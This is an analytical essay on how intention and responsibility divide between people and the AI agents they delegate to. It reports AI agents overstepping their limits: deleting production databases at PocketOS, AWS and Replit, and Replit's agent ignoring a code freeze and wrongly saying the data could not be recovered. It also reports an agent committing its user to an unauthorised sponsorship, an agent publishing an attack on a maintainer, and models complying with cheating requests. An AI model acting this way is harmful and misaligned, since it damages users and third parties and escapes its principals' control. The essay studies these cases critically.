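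Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that hybrid groups of humans and robots can't be morally responsible for what they do. They adopt the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, which considers how an agent came to be the way it is as well as what it can do now. They think a robot, as a product of engineering, would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires even if it had every ability a moral agent needs. They add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

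Companies are designed too. Their founders choose the aims and write the rules, so an argument that denies robots responsibility because of their origins also threatens corporate responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä seem willing to accept this. According to List, they argue against the moral responsibility of both robots and collectives, and their paper *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* describes it as the standard view that neither are moral agents. Anyone who thinks an oil company can be to blame for a spill will want a different argument against hybrids.

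Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about blame, a mixed group could still have intentions. Many animals pursue goals without being able to judge whether they ought to, and the hospital team might be similar. Philosophers are still debating whether such a group can be blameworthy. A 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, opened with David Storrs-Fox's talk "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?"

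### A test for when several parts make one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a more exact test, based only on behaviour. Several agents count as one collective agent if a simpler model, with a single agent rationally pursuing a goal, correctly predicts what they do together. The model must also predict what they would do if, for example, the rewards changed or one of them wanted something different.

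More formally, let *V* be the outcome in a detailed model of all the parts and *W* the outcome in the one-agent model. We need a translation τ from detailed outcomes to simple ones, and a translation ω from changes in the detailed model to changes in the simple one. The one-agent model is valid if, for every change *y* that we can translate,

P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*W* after ω(*y*)).

In other words, changing the real system and then simplifying the result gives the same outcome as simplifying first and then making the change. The test also requires that a "non-trivial" agent's behaviour differ between at least some circumstances. Without this condition the test would be too easy, because any behaviour fits an agent that is indifferent to everything.

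Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the test with a common kind of learning program that has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part seeks reward on its own, since the critic's only goal is accurate prediction and the actor's only goal is a high rating. Yet together they choose whichever action brings the most reward, and their choice changes if someone changes which actions are rewarded. They therefore pass the test as a single agent that seeks reward.

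The manager and her agent could work in much the same way, with her judging what matters and the agent acting on her judgements. We can test this by imagining different priorities. If she had cared more about the budget review on Thursday, she would have said so, and the agent would have made different proposals. A model that treats the pair as a single agent pursuing her priorities would have predicted this fairly well. The same model fails for Tuesday, because she would have typed the same five words whichever meeting she cared about, and the agent would still have deleted the smaller one. The model would fit Tuesday if the pair's goal were to keep the larger meetings, but that was the agent's rule, and adding the manager to the model explains nothing further.

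Wanting the same thing isn't enough to pass the test either. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an abstract game, which we can turn into a scheduling problem. The manager chooses which day to keep free, and the agent chooses which day to move the clashing meetings to. Both want the highest possible number in this table.

| | Agent moves meetings to Monday | Agent moves meetings to Wednesday |
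|---|---|---|
| Manager keeps Monday free | 1 | 0 |
| Manager keeps Wednesday free | 0 | 2 |

If both have settled on Monday, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone, so two agents who each respond as well as possible to the other may stay with Monday. A single planner would always choose Wednesday, which makes the one-agent model's prediction wrong even though the two share exactly the same goal. The model becomes correct if each party chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. In an office, one of them could suggest Wednesday.

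The test is useful because it gives different answers for Tuesday and Thursday and shows what would have to change for either answer to be different. But Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. Passing shows only that the pair behaves like one agent, which would be enough for Dennett but not for Searle.

### A chat session has no constitution

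Companies keep minutes, hold votes and give particular people the authority to decide. A person and an AI assistant usually have no such procedures, and haven't settled which of them decides what, when a question is closed, or what happens if they disagree. List quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that an organised group is more than a list of its members because it also has a method for deciding. By that standard, the manager and her agent are closer to two individuals than to an organised group. List adds that many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees, so outsiders can challenge a company's decision and get reasons from the company itself. If the client complained to the manager and her agent, she would get reasons from one or the other, but not from the two as a group.

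Jørgensen and colleagues have some evidence that the way a group makes decisions affects how well its behavior can be predicted by treating it as a single agent. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. They then changed what the citizens wanted and tried to predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. When countries adopted the middle vote, this approach cut the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming that nothing would change. When the same countries each let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the predictions were 9% worse than that assumption. A chat in which either party may settle a question, depending on who gets to it first, seems more like the random system, although neither party is chosen at random.

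The objection is much weaker against the hospital team, which has fixed members, a list of questions and a rule for combining the answers. An assistant that keeps its instructions from day to day and must follow agreed rules about who decides what would also come closer to having a constitution.

However, an organisation usually creates those procedures. The hospital set up the vote, can change the rule and would still exist if it replaced all three members, so it is a more plausible group agent than the team. Similarly, suppose the manager's firm lets software cancel outside meetings to protect internal ones, and keeps this policy after several clients complain. We would then have a better case for saying that the firm intended such cancellations than that the manager and her agent did.

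### Would blaming the team excuse the people in it?

If we can blame the team, its human members have an obvious excuse. The doctor can say that the team prescribed the drug, the pharmacist that she voted against it on safety grounds, and the hospital that it followed the procedure. "The team did it" would be as convenient as "the algorithm did it", the excuse List worries people will use when they delegate risky decisions to AI.

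List and Pettit argue that a group's responsibility adds to that of its members rather than replacing it. People can be responsible for what a group does through the roles they knowingly and willingly play in it. They may carry out its decisions, authorise them as directors or owners do, or design how it works. If the antibiotic harms the patient, these people can't just say that the team is responsible. We can still ask the doctor why she gave it, the hospital's managers why they approved the voting rule, and whoever designed the rule why they let a single vote from software overrule a pharmacist on safety.

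Looking only at individuals has its own dangers. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks this was partly because the law focused on individual guilt and didn't treat the company as something that could be responsible.

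But List himself insists that wanting someone to blame doesn't create a group that can take the blame. He proposes that people or companies could take over responsibility for what their AI systems do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that such agreements can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only by relying on claims about group responsibility that need their own justification. The ferry company had assets to pay a fine, a licence that could be suspended and procedures that could be reformed. The manager and her agent have none of these as a pair, so any compensation for the client would have to come from the manager, her firm or the company that sold the agent.

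## When a person delegates a goal, which of the agent's steps did the person intend?

The client whose Tuesday meeting was cancelled got the news in an email from the manager's own address, so she believes the manager cancelled it. She may well be right, even though the manager knew nothing about it, because people can do things through others who act in their name. That doesn't settle whether the manager *intended* to cancel.

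### Acting through someone else

Some actions can't be done through someone else. Ludwig (2017) points out in *Proxy Agency* that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it for you. But you can sell a house by giving someone a power of attorney, the legal authority to act in your name, and letting them sign the papers. Ludwig uses the term proxy agency for cases like this, where, under the right conditions, what one person or group does counts as another's having done something.

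Someone else's signature can count as my selling a house. Ludwig explains this by comparison with chess, where a piece of wood counts as the king only because both players accept it in that role. Similarly, a company can announce something through a spokesperson because it has given her the role and the message, and the audience accepts that what she says in that role commits the company. The company has announced nothing if it never appointed her or if the audience doesn't recognize her as its spokesperson.

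The calendar agent's email seems to have met both conditions. The manager gave the agent access to her email and told it to clear the conflicts, and the client took the message as hers. So there is a good case that the manager called off the meeting through the agent.

It doesn't follow that she did so intentionally. In another of Ludwig's examples, I let someone invest my money as she thinks best. I count as buying and selling shares, and I intentionally handle my investments through her, but I don't intentionally buy the particular shares she picks. If a club asks its president to hire office staff and he hires John Smith, the club intentionally hired staff, but only the president intentionally hired Smith. Anscombe's point about descriptions applies here across two people. The person who delegates acts intentionally under the general description, but only the person who chooses the details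 acts intentionally under the specific one.

### Where the authority stops

What a proxy does counts as the act of the principal (the person or group she acts for) only within the limits of the authorisation, and people rarely spell those limits out. If a company's spokesperson insults a competitor, the company hasn't necessarily insulted anyone. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* gives the example of asking someone to repair a car's brakes. Nobody would bother to authorise the half-inch socket or say which way to turn it, and nobody would think the request covered opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering the necessary parts is a less clear case, and most people would probably want to know the price first.

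Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, adds that you can't authorise someone to do what you have no right to do yourself. You can authorise an estate agent to sell your house, but not your neighbour's. If a proxy acts within her powers, Garcia-Godinez treats the principal as the author of the act, and the principal must compensate anyone it harms. If she exceeds her powers, she is the author, although the principal may still be liable for failing to supervise her.

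Software is hard to fit into this scheme. Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an autonomous agent that has accepted its role, and contrasts a proxy with a dog, whose owner pays for the damage it does even though it wasn't acting on his behalf. Unlike a dog, an AI agent can interpret an instruction and write to a client in someone's name. But if the agent exceeds its authority, treating it as the author of the act leaves the client with nobody to collect damages from. Someone who denies that software can accept a role could say instead that the manager used the agent to cancel the meeting, as she might use an automatic reply to decline an invitation. The question about intention would remain, because she would still have set up the agent without knowing which particular choices it would make.

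The authority to act for someone is also different from control over the software. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls this authority a mandate, which the principal can revoke, and notes that a vendor may run an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer. If the manager withdrew her instruction, the agent would no longer have the authority to write to her clients, even if it was still running on the vendor's servers. Ludwig allows proxies to appoint further proxies if they are authorized to. If the agent handed half the calendar to a second agent, the manager would be one stage further removed from the second agent's steps, and she might not know that it existed.

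### Four kinds of step

Whether a person intended a step depends on how it relates to the goal and to what she expected.

| Kind of step | Example from the calendar | Did the manager intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal means | The agent moves a lunch by half an hour and tells the guest | Yes, as part of sorting out the clashes, though not that lunch in particular |
| Foreseen but unwanted means | She expects the agent to drop the client meeting and would rather it didn't | Only if her plan relies on it |
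| Unforeseen means to the right goal | The agent drops the client meeting, which never crossed her mind | No |
| New goal | The agent reads the client's reply and tries to sell her something | No |

It is fairly easy to say whether a person intended an agent's steps when those steps are ordinary means to the goal. Bratman's traveller plans to fly home but leaves open how he will get to the airport, and whichever ordinary way he chooses will be part of what he planned. The manager likewise leaves such details for the agent to settle.

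A person sometimes intends a means that she foresees but does not want. Suppose that neither of Tuesday's meetings can move and the director insists on the budget review, so the only way to clear Tuesday is to drop the client. If the manager knows this and still tells the agent to clear the week, she intends to drop the client, however much she regrets it, just as someone with toothache intends to have the tooth out. But if either meeting could move, and she merely suspects that the agent will do something crude, the loss of the client is only a side effect by Bratman's test, though she could hardly complain that the agent had surprised her.

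The actual cancellation on Tuesday was an unforeseen means to the right goal. If the agent had instead noticed that two clashing entries were the same meeting typed twice and deleted one, the manager wouldn't have foreseen that either, but she would have been delighted. So whether she foresaw a step and whether she authorised it are separate questions. On Tuesday, the word "clear" arguably covered deleting a meeting, but not necessarily writing to a client.

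A new goal can look much like an unforeseen means. To distinguish them, Yao checks the interaction log, the dated record of what the person asked and what the agent did, for a chain of subgoals or tool calls that links the harmful step, as a means, to the person's goal. If there is one, the agent took a means, perhaps an unauthorised one. If there isn't, or if the agent was pursuing a new final aim that it never put to the person, it substituted a goal. Yao also asks whether the step was irreversible, affected third parties or had legal consequences. Those features create a duty to confirm the step with the person, but they don't determine whether it was a means or a new goal.

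The rule depends heavily on how broadly the person stated the goal. A sales pitch has nothing to do with clearing calendar conflicts, but if the manager had told the agent to "look after my clients", the pitch might have counted as a means. The broader the instruction, the fewer steps could count as pursuing a new goal. Narrowing the goal also causes trouble, because if the manager's real goal was to attend the meetings that mattered, cancelling one of them wasn't a means to it.

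A step can also change category over time. If the manager loses a client this way and types the same five words next month, she can't call a second loss unforeseen.

### A sponsorship in Davos

Heyneman asked his agent for a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and it committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Yao classes the sponsorship as a means the agent selected, because the agent was still working on getting him to Davos. Yao also argues that a general request for access doesn't authorise a five-figure commitment. That seems right. In Ludwig's terms, Heyneman intentionally sought a place at the event through his agent but did not intentionally sponsor anything.

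The organisers disagreed. They had apparently accepted the agent as speaking for him, which is the audience's half of Ludwig's mechanism. But an audience can't supply the other half, because then anyone who sounded official enough could commit a stranger to a sponsorship.

The price matters more than the type of act. If the agent had paid a registration fee of 30 francs, Heyneman would presumably not have minded, and we would call it a normal means. Somewhere between 30 and 24,000 francs, paying to get in stopped being something he had left to the agent. That limit depends on what he could afford. An assistant who knew him might have guessed it, and a spending cap would have settled it in advance. His arrangements with the agent could also have changed that limit. Yao thinks a user who knowingly gave an agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments might share the fault.

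Heyneman did intend the smaller payment he eventually made. He presumably didn't want to pay it, but he chose it himself as the way to attend.

### An attack on a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. As he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and he had set aside the task the code addressed for beginners to learn on. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

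The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quotes their account in a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*. They had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. They also told it to blog often about its work, so they could follow it there instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they didn't tell it to attack Shambaugh and didn't read its post about him before it went up.

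Nobody can check whether the operator directed the attack, so Shambaugh gives odds. He puts 75% on the agent having acted without the operator's direction or approval, 20% on the operator having ordered or approved the attack, and 5% on a human having written it or prompted it by hand in a chat. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cites the speed of the research and writing, and the attack's timing, eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during those hours, and had an obvious interest in denying it.

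If the operator ordered the attack, they intended it. If the agent acted alone, the attack is hard to classify. The operator wanted fixes submitted, and pressuring a maintainer is one way to get a fix accepted, so the attack might have been an unforeseen means to the operator's goal. Or the agent may have given up on the code and been retaliating, which would be a new goal. Yao leans towards treating the attack as the agent's own drift, because the operator's instructions gave no basis for its content. But under Yao's rule, a logged chain from "get the fix accepted" to "shame the maintainer" would make the attack a means, and no such log is public. An experiment based on Ward and colleagues' test would restart the agent from the moment of the rejection, have another maintainer accept the code, and check whether the agent still publishes the attack.

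The agent also had a personality file, which included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and never stand down, and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The only real rule, according to the file, was not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". So the operator can say that the agent broke an explicit, if rather loose, instruction. The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared. If the operator wrote them, Shambaugh thinks the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy. If the agent added them, even its disposition to pick fights came from its permission to edit the file. He suspects the truth is in between.

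On either version, the operator didn't intend the attack. They did intend the agent to answer maintainers however it liked, without asking, and under that description the agent did what they wanted. Ludwig's investor is in a similar position when his agent picks a bad share. But the investor chose someone whose judgement he had reason to trust, in an area where bad outcomes fall mostly on himself. The operator let software they were testing deal with strangers, and Shambaugh bore the consequences of its judgement.

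The operator's later conduct also matters. After hearing about the reaction, they told the agent to act more professionally and let it run for six more days. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they apologised "if" the experiment had harmed the developer. Keeping the agent running can't make the first attack intentional in retrospect, but a second attack in those six days would have been a foreseen risk.

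Whether a human directed the attack matters a good deal for judging the operator. Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference, since harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way, and that is true of the danger to the next maintainer.

### Breaking into the wrong system

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in some of its cybersecurity tests, models had entered real systems after being told they were in a simulation. These break-ins don't quite fit any of the four kinds of step. Breaking in was the normal means, and the testers had asked for it, but there was a mistake about what the models were breaking into.

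In Anscombe's example, a man makes the same kind of mistake when he saws up Smith's plank without knowing whose it is. The testers intended a model to break into a practice target and did not intend it to break into a stranger's computer, although one action fitted both descriptions. If models have intentions, the model too could have intended the action only under the first description.

A man who takes the wrong black umbrella from a stand because he thinks it is his isn't a thief. Lawyers call his error a mistake of fact. The excuse is weaker if somebody else's name is on the handle, and it fails if he would have taken the umbrella even knowing it wasn't his.

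Both points apply to a model. A real system may show plenty of signs that it is real, such as a working company website or the records of actual customers. If the log shows that a model noticed such signs and carried on, the original instruction excuses much less. Testers could check whether the model would have gone ahead anyway by repeating the task in a sealed environment and telling it that the target is real. A model that still breaks in wasn't relying on the belief that it was in a simulation. Testers would need to interpret the result carefully, because the added sentence might change more than that belief, as it did with GPT-4 and the explosives instructions.

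The people running such a test may also wrongly believe that they have sealed the environment. As Garcia-Godinez would say, they can't authorise entry to a system that isn't theirs, so their permission doesn't justify it. Whether they are excused depends on how carefully they checked before telling the model that nothing was real. If the model relies on what they say and has no evidence to the contrary, the mistake is theirs.

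### Do people cheat more when they can be vague?

Heyneman and the manager were vague because they were busy, but other people may have worse reasons. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to ask explicitly.

Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point reported, so a reported six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

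| How participants gave the instruction | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No machine: they reported the rolls themselves | Report a false number | About 95% (90–98%) |
| Explicit rules for each possible roll | Write down, for example, "if 2, report 6" | About 75% (67–81%) |
| A choice of three sets of training examples | Pick a set with inflated reports | About 50% (43–60%) |
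| A dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Turn the dial towards profit | About 15% (8–19%) |

The fall from 75% to 15% is very large for a change of interface. Köbis and colleagues attribute it to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest, since a dial lets them ask for more money without mentioning a false report. The drop from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers, because writing out a false rule is about as blatant as telling the lie oneself.

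In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were about as honest as the people in the first study. The researchers had expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more people, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. So there was no sign that people delegated *in order to* be vague, though they made use of vagueness when they had it.

The result most relevant to AI agents is less dramatic. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules, although independent raters put the share at 40%. There was also no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. The manager, Heyneman and the operator all gave their instructions in words, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about people like them. The stakes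 were also tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls.

Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded. When an instruction asked for full cheating, human agents often refused, even though they earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the rates may not hold for newer ones. But the comparison shows that a person who delegates to compliant software loses the safeguard of a human agent, who must also decide to cheat and may refuse.

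### Vague on purpose

In the die game, the only way to earn more than the dice allow is to report a number higher than the roll. People who understood this and turned the dial towards profit intended to cheat, even if they could say that they never told the machine to lie. Like the manager who knows that she can clear Tuesday only by dropping the client, they intended the end and knew that it had just one means, so they intended the means. Ludwig's investor could similarly say that he never asked for a share he had never heard of, but his case is different because he can hope for more money from good judgement.

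It is less certain how many participants did understand what the machine would do. Köbis and colleagues showed the three sets of training examples to a separate group, and that group's most common predictions of the machine's behavior were correct. This result doesn't cover the dial, and someone who set it one notch from the middle may have had no definite idea what the machine would do.

Hints are easier to interpret. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought right, then added "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The participant could later cite the first part in their defence, but the second part serves a purpose only if the machine treats it as a request.

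A person who was merely tired of notifications might have written the operator's instruction, "you respond, dont ask me". So it helps to ask Anscombe's "Why?" about the vagueness, that is, why the person left the means open. The manager left them open because specifying them would have defeated the purpose of using an agent. If she had left them open to avoid hearing what the agent would do to the client, her ignorance would have been part of the plan.

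People often delegate a goal without wanting to know the details, and this alone doesn't show that they intend anything wrong. Someone who hires a plumber, for example, would rather not hear about the pipes. Not wanting to know is suspicious only when a person thinks the details may include something she would have to forbid. Even then, she may be reckless without intending the result. A participant who turned the dial to profit without thinking might have been content with honest reports, whereas one who meant the machine to cheat would have been disappointed by them.

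Bratman's test could distinguish these two participants. Suppose the machine reports the rolls accurately and the earnings are low. The careless participant would accept the money, while the other would look for a stronger hint or turn the dial further. Researchers could count how many people do each by showing them the machine's reports and letting them revise their instructions.

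## Who intended the damage when a coding agent deleted live systems?

Most people who delegate work to an agent want an ordinary job done, such as fixing a bug, and aren't hoping for anything underhand. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents doing such jobs deleted production systems, the live ones that customers use. Nobody has suggested that the people involved secretly wanted this. But they gave their agents very different instructions, which affects how much of the damage we can trace to their intentions.

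### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for managing car-rental bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of its founder, Crane. On 24 April 2026, the company was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging. The agent found login details that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single command to Railway. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to have gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record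 of their bookings.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could delete anything else. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway and accepts part of the blame. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its website didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and Crane's had the widest powers available. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately.

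Railway knew about that difference, apparently before Crane's loss. In the forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same command on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.

Railway recovered the PocketOS data within days and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

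### Thirteen hours at Amazon

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system the previous December. According to Reuters' summary, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. GeekWire reports that one senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

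Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, but that an engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) broader "than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

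Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

### A code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes programs from plain-language descriptions. He declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies, and claimed that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin did get the data back.

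Replit had used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr says it never imagined. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began to separate development and live data automatically.

It is unclear what the agent was trying to do. SaaStr says it "panicked" when its database queries came back empty and ran destructive commands, but the claim of panic comes from the agent's own explanation. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident with a more ordinary cause. In their version, an agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests, which rebuild a table in a database shared with the live site. Agents built on five current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. None did so in the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a separate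 temporary database.

The public accounts don't settle whether Replit's agent lost the data as a side effect of running tests, or directed commands at the database and chose the deletion as a means to some other end.

| | PocketOS | Kiro | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the goal? | Crane's company: finish a task in staging | AWS engineers: resolve an issue | Lemkin: build an app, then change nothing during the freeze |
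| Who held the plan? | The agent: delete a volume to fix the login details | The agent: delete and recreate the environment | The agent, though its plan is unclear |
| Who took the step? | The agent | The agent, with an engineer's permissions | The agent |
| What did the users know? | Crane didn't know what the token could do | They had left Kiro to work alone, according to the newspaper's source | Lemkin didn't know that development and live data shared a database |
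| What did the company that ran the system know? | Railway knew that deletion by command was immediate | Amazon says the role was broader than expected, but not who expected otherwise | Replit had built the shared database |
| What had the agent been told? | Not to guess, and not to run destructive git commands unasked | Not public | To make no changes |
| Who set the permissions? | Crane created the token; Railway decided what it could do | Someone at Amazon | Replit |

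### What the theories say

None of the theories implies that Crane, Lemkin or the engineers intended to lose a live system. The theories disagree about who intended the deletion itself, mostly in Kiro's case.

| Theory | PocketOS | Kiro | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared intention | Not shared | Shared only if an engineer knew the plan and went along with it | Not shared |
| Extended mind | Not Crane's intention | Not the engineers', if Kiro worked alone | Not Lemkin's; at most his slip |
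| Team intention | None | Possibly Amazon's, depending on its policy | None |
| Delegation | Outside what Crane left to the agent | Possibly within what the engineers left to Kiro | Outside, because Lemkin had forbidden it |

The theories agree most firmly about Replit, because Lemkin had told the agent what not to do. His plan and the agent's didn't mesh. Nor did the pair behave like a single agent with his priorities, which would have stopped when he switched from building to freezing. Jørgensen and colleagues use this kind of change to test for a collective agent. Lemkin's public complaint that the tool "ignores all orders" sounds a little like a complaint against a partner who has broken a joint commitment. But he could declare and lift the freeze alone, so in Gilbert's terms it was an order, not a joint commitment.

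Even if Crane's files count as part of his mind, he didn't know that he had given the agent the means to delete his database. PocketOS looks like a better case for the extended mind because the token was in his own files, and perhaps a file can hold part of a person's memory, as Otto's notebook did. But the file held only the token, and the information about what the token could do was on Railway's side.

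If software can have intentions, the PocketOS agent probably intended to delete a volume without intending to delete the production database. It would then be like Anscombe's man who saws a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. Crane intended neither deletion, since deleting storage is not a normal way to deal with mismatched login details in a test system.

In the Kiro case, who intended the deletion depends on the theory and on facts that Amazon hasn't published. Engineers often repair a cloud environment by rebuilding it from scratch. If these engineers gave Kiro a problem and left the method to it, then on Ludwig's account they may have intentionally repaired the system through Kiro, much as the investor in his example intentionally handles his investments through someone else. They still wouldn't have intended this particular deletion. To share an intention with Kiro, an engineer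 would also have needed to know enough about its plan to fit her own plans around it. If she read the plan and approved it, she intended the deletion in the ordinary way, and a theory of shared intention adds little.

A theory of group agents allows for a possibility the other theories miss, that Amazon itself held the intention. Amazon built the agent, employed the engineers and controlled the permissions. Unlike a person working with a chatbot, it also has procedures for making decisions as a group. If it had a policy of letting agents repair live systems unsupervised, then it intended unsupervised repairs, even if no engineer would have chosen to work that way, and the outage was a risk of those repairs. If a few engineers instead skipped the approval requests to save time, there is no reason to attribute the intention to Amazon.

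### Could a person have made the same mistake?

Amazon mainly argues that the same problem could have arisen with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is clearly right about permissions, since a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. People also delete the wrong thing without any help from AI, as the Railway customer did on 13 April. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes how an engineer at the software company GitLab, working late in January 2017 to repair a standby copy of a database, lost the company's production database when he cleared a data directory. He realised his mistake a second or two later.

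But Amazon needs to show more than that a person *could* have done it. The GitLab engineer and the Railway customer had good reason to delete something, but picked the wrong target. If the Financial Times is right, Kiro deleted what it meant to delete, and its mistake was thinking this was a sensible way to fix the problem. Broad permissions explain how Kiro could carry out its plan, but not why it had that plan.

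*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents had the same permissions to reach production databases and run commands without asking. Two of the agents deleted tables on production systems, but this did no harm because in each case the developer had just created the table as scratch space and intended to rebuild it. The deletions were acceptable because they fitted what the developer was trying to do, which we can't tell from the access controls.

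The experiments by Wang and colleagues give Amazon some support. They compared 108 replications of reported incidents with controls that lacked only the hazard blamed for the harm, such as a shared database. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained only 2%. So the surroundings mattered much more than the choice of model. But an AI model made the decisions in every session. Testing Amazon's claim would require giving human engineers the same task and permissions and counting how many deleted the environment.

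Kiro's own case, however, is slight evidence that broad permissions are not enough to cause such a deletion. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the incident in their cloud simulation. They also tried a version with two commercial coding agents, and neither deleted the environment in any of six sessions. If broad permissions were enough, we would expect at least an occasional deletion. The evidence is weak because these agents ran newer models and the public reports leave out what happened in the session before Kiro made its choice.

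"User error" is also a strange description if the role granted broader permissions than the engineer expected, because the mistake may then belong to whoever configured the role. Amazon has shown that a human mistake was a cause of the outage, but Kiro's decision can also be a cause, since the environment would have survived if either had been absent. The peer-review rule doesn't favour Amazon's explanation either, because a second engineer might have caught the excessive permissions but might equally have caught Kiro's plan.

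### What did the agent confess to?

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this answer as decisive, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

Some of the confession is easy to confirm, but Crane already knew those parts. The agent quoted rules that Crane says match his project's rules and Cursor's published instructions, so it evidently had access to them when it wrote its answer. It also said that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, agrees.

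Other parts are less reliable. The agent cited a rule against running destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion, though the agent certainly violated its spirit. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says the agent was reportedly told not to touch production, but Crane's post quotes no such rule.

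More importantly, the agent confessed to carelessness, not to intending the damage. It wrote that it thought the volume belonged to staging. If we believe that, the agent didn't knowingly destroy Crane's data, so he can't easily use the confession to prove that it did.

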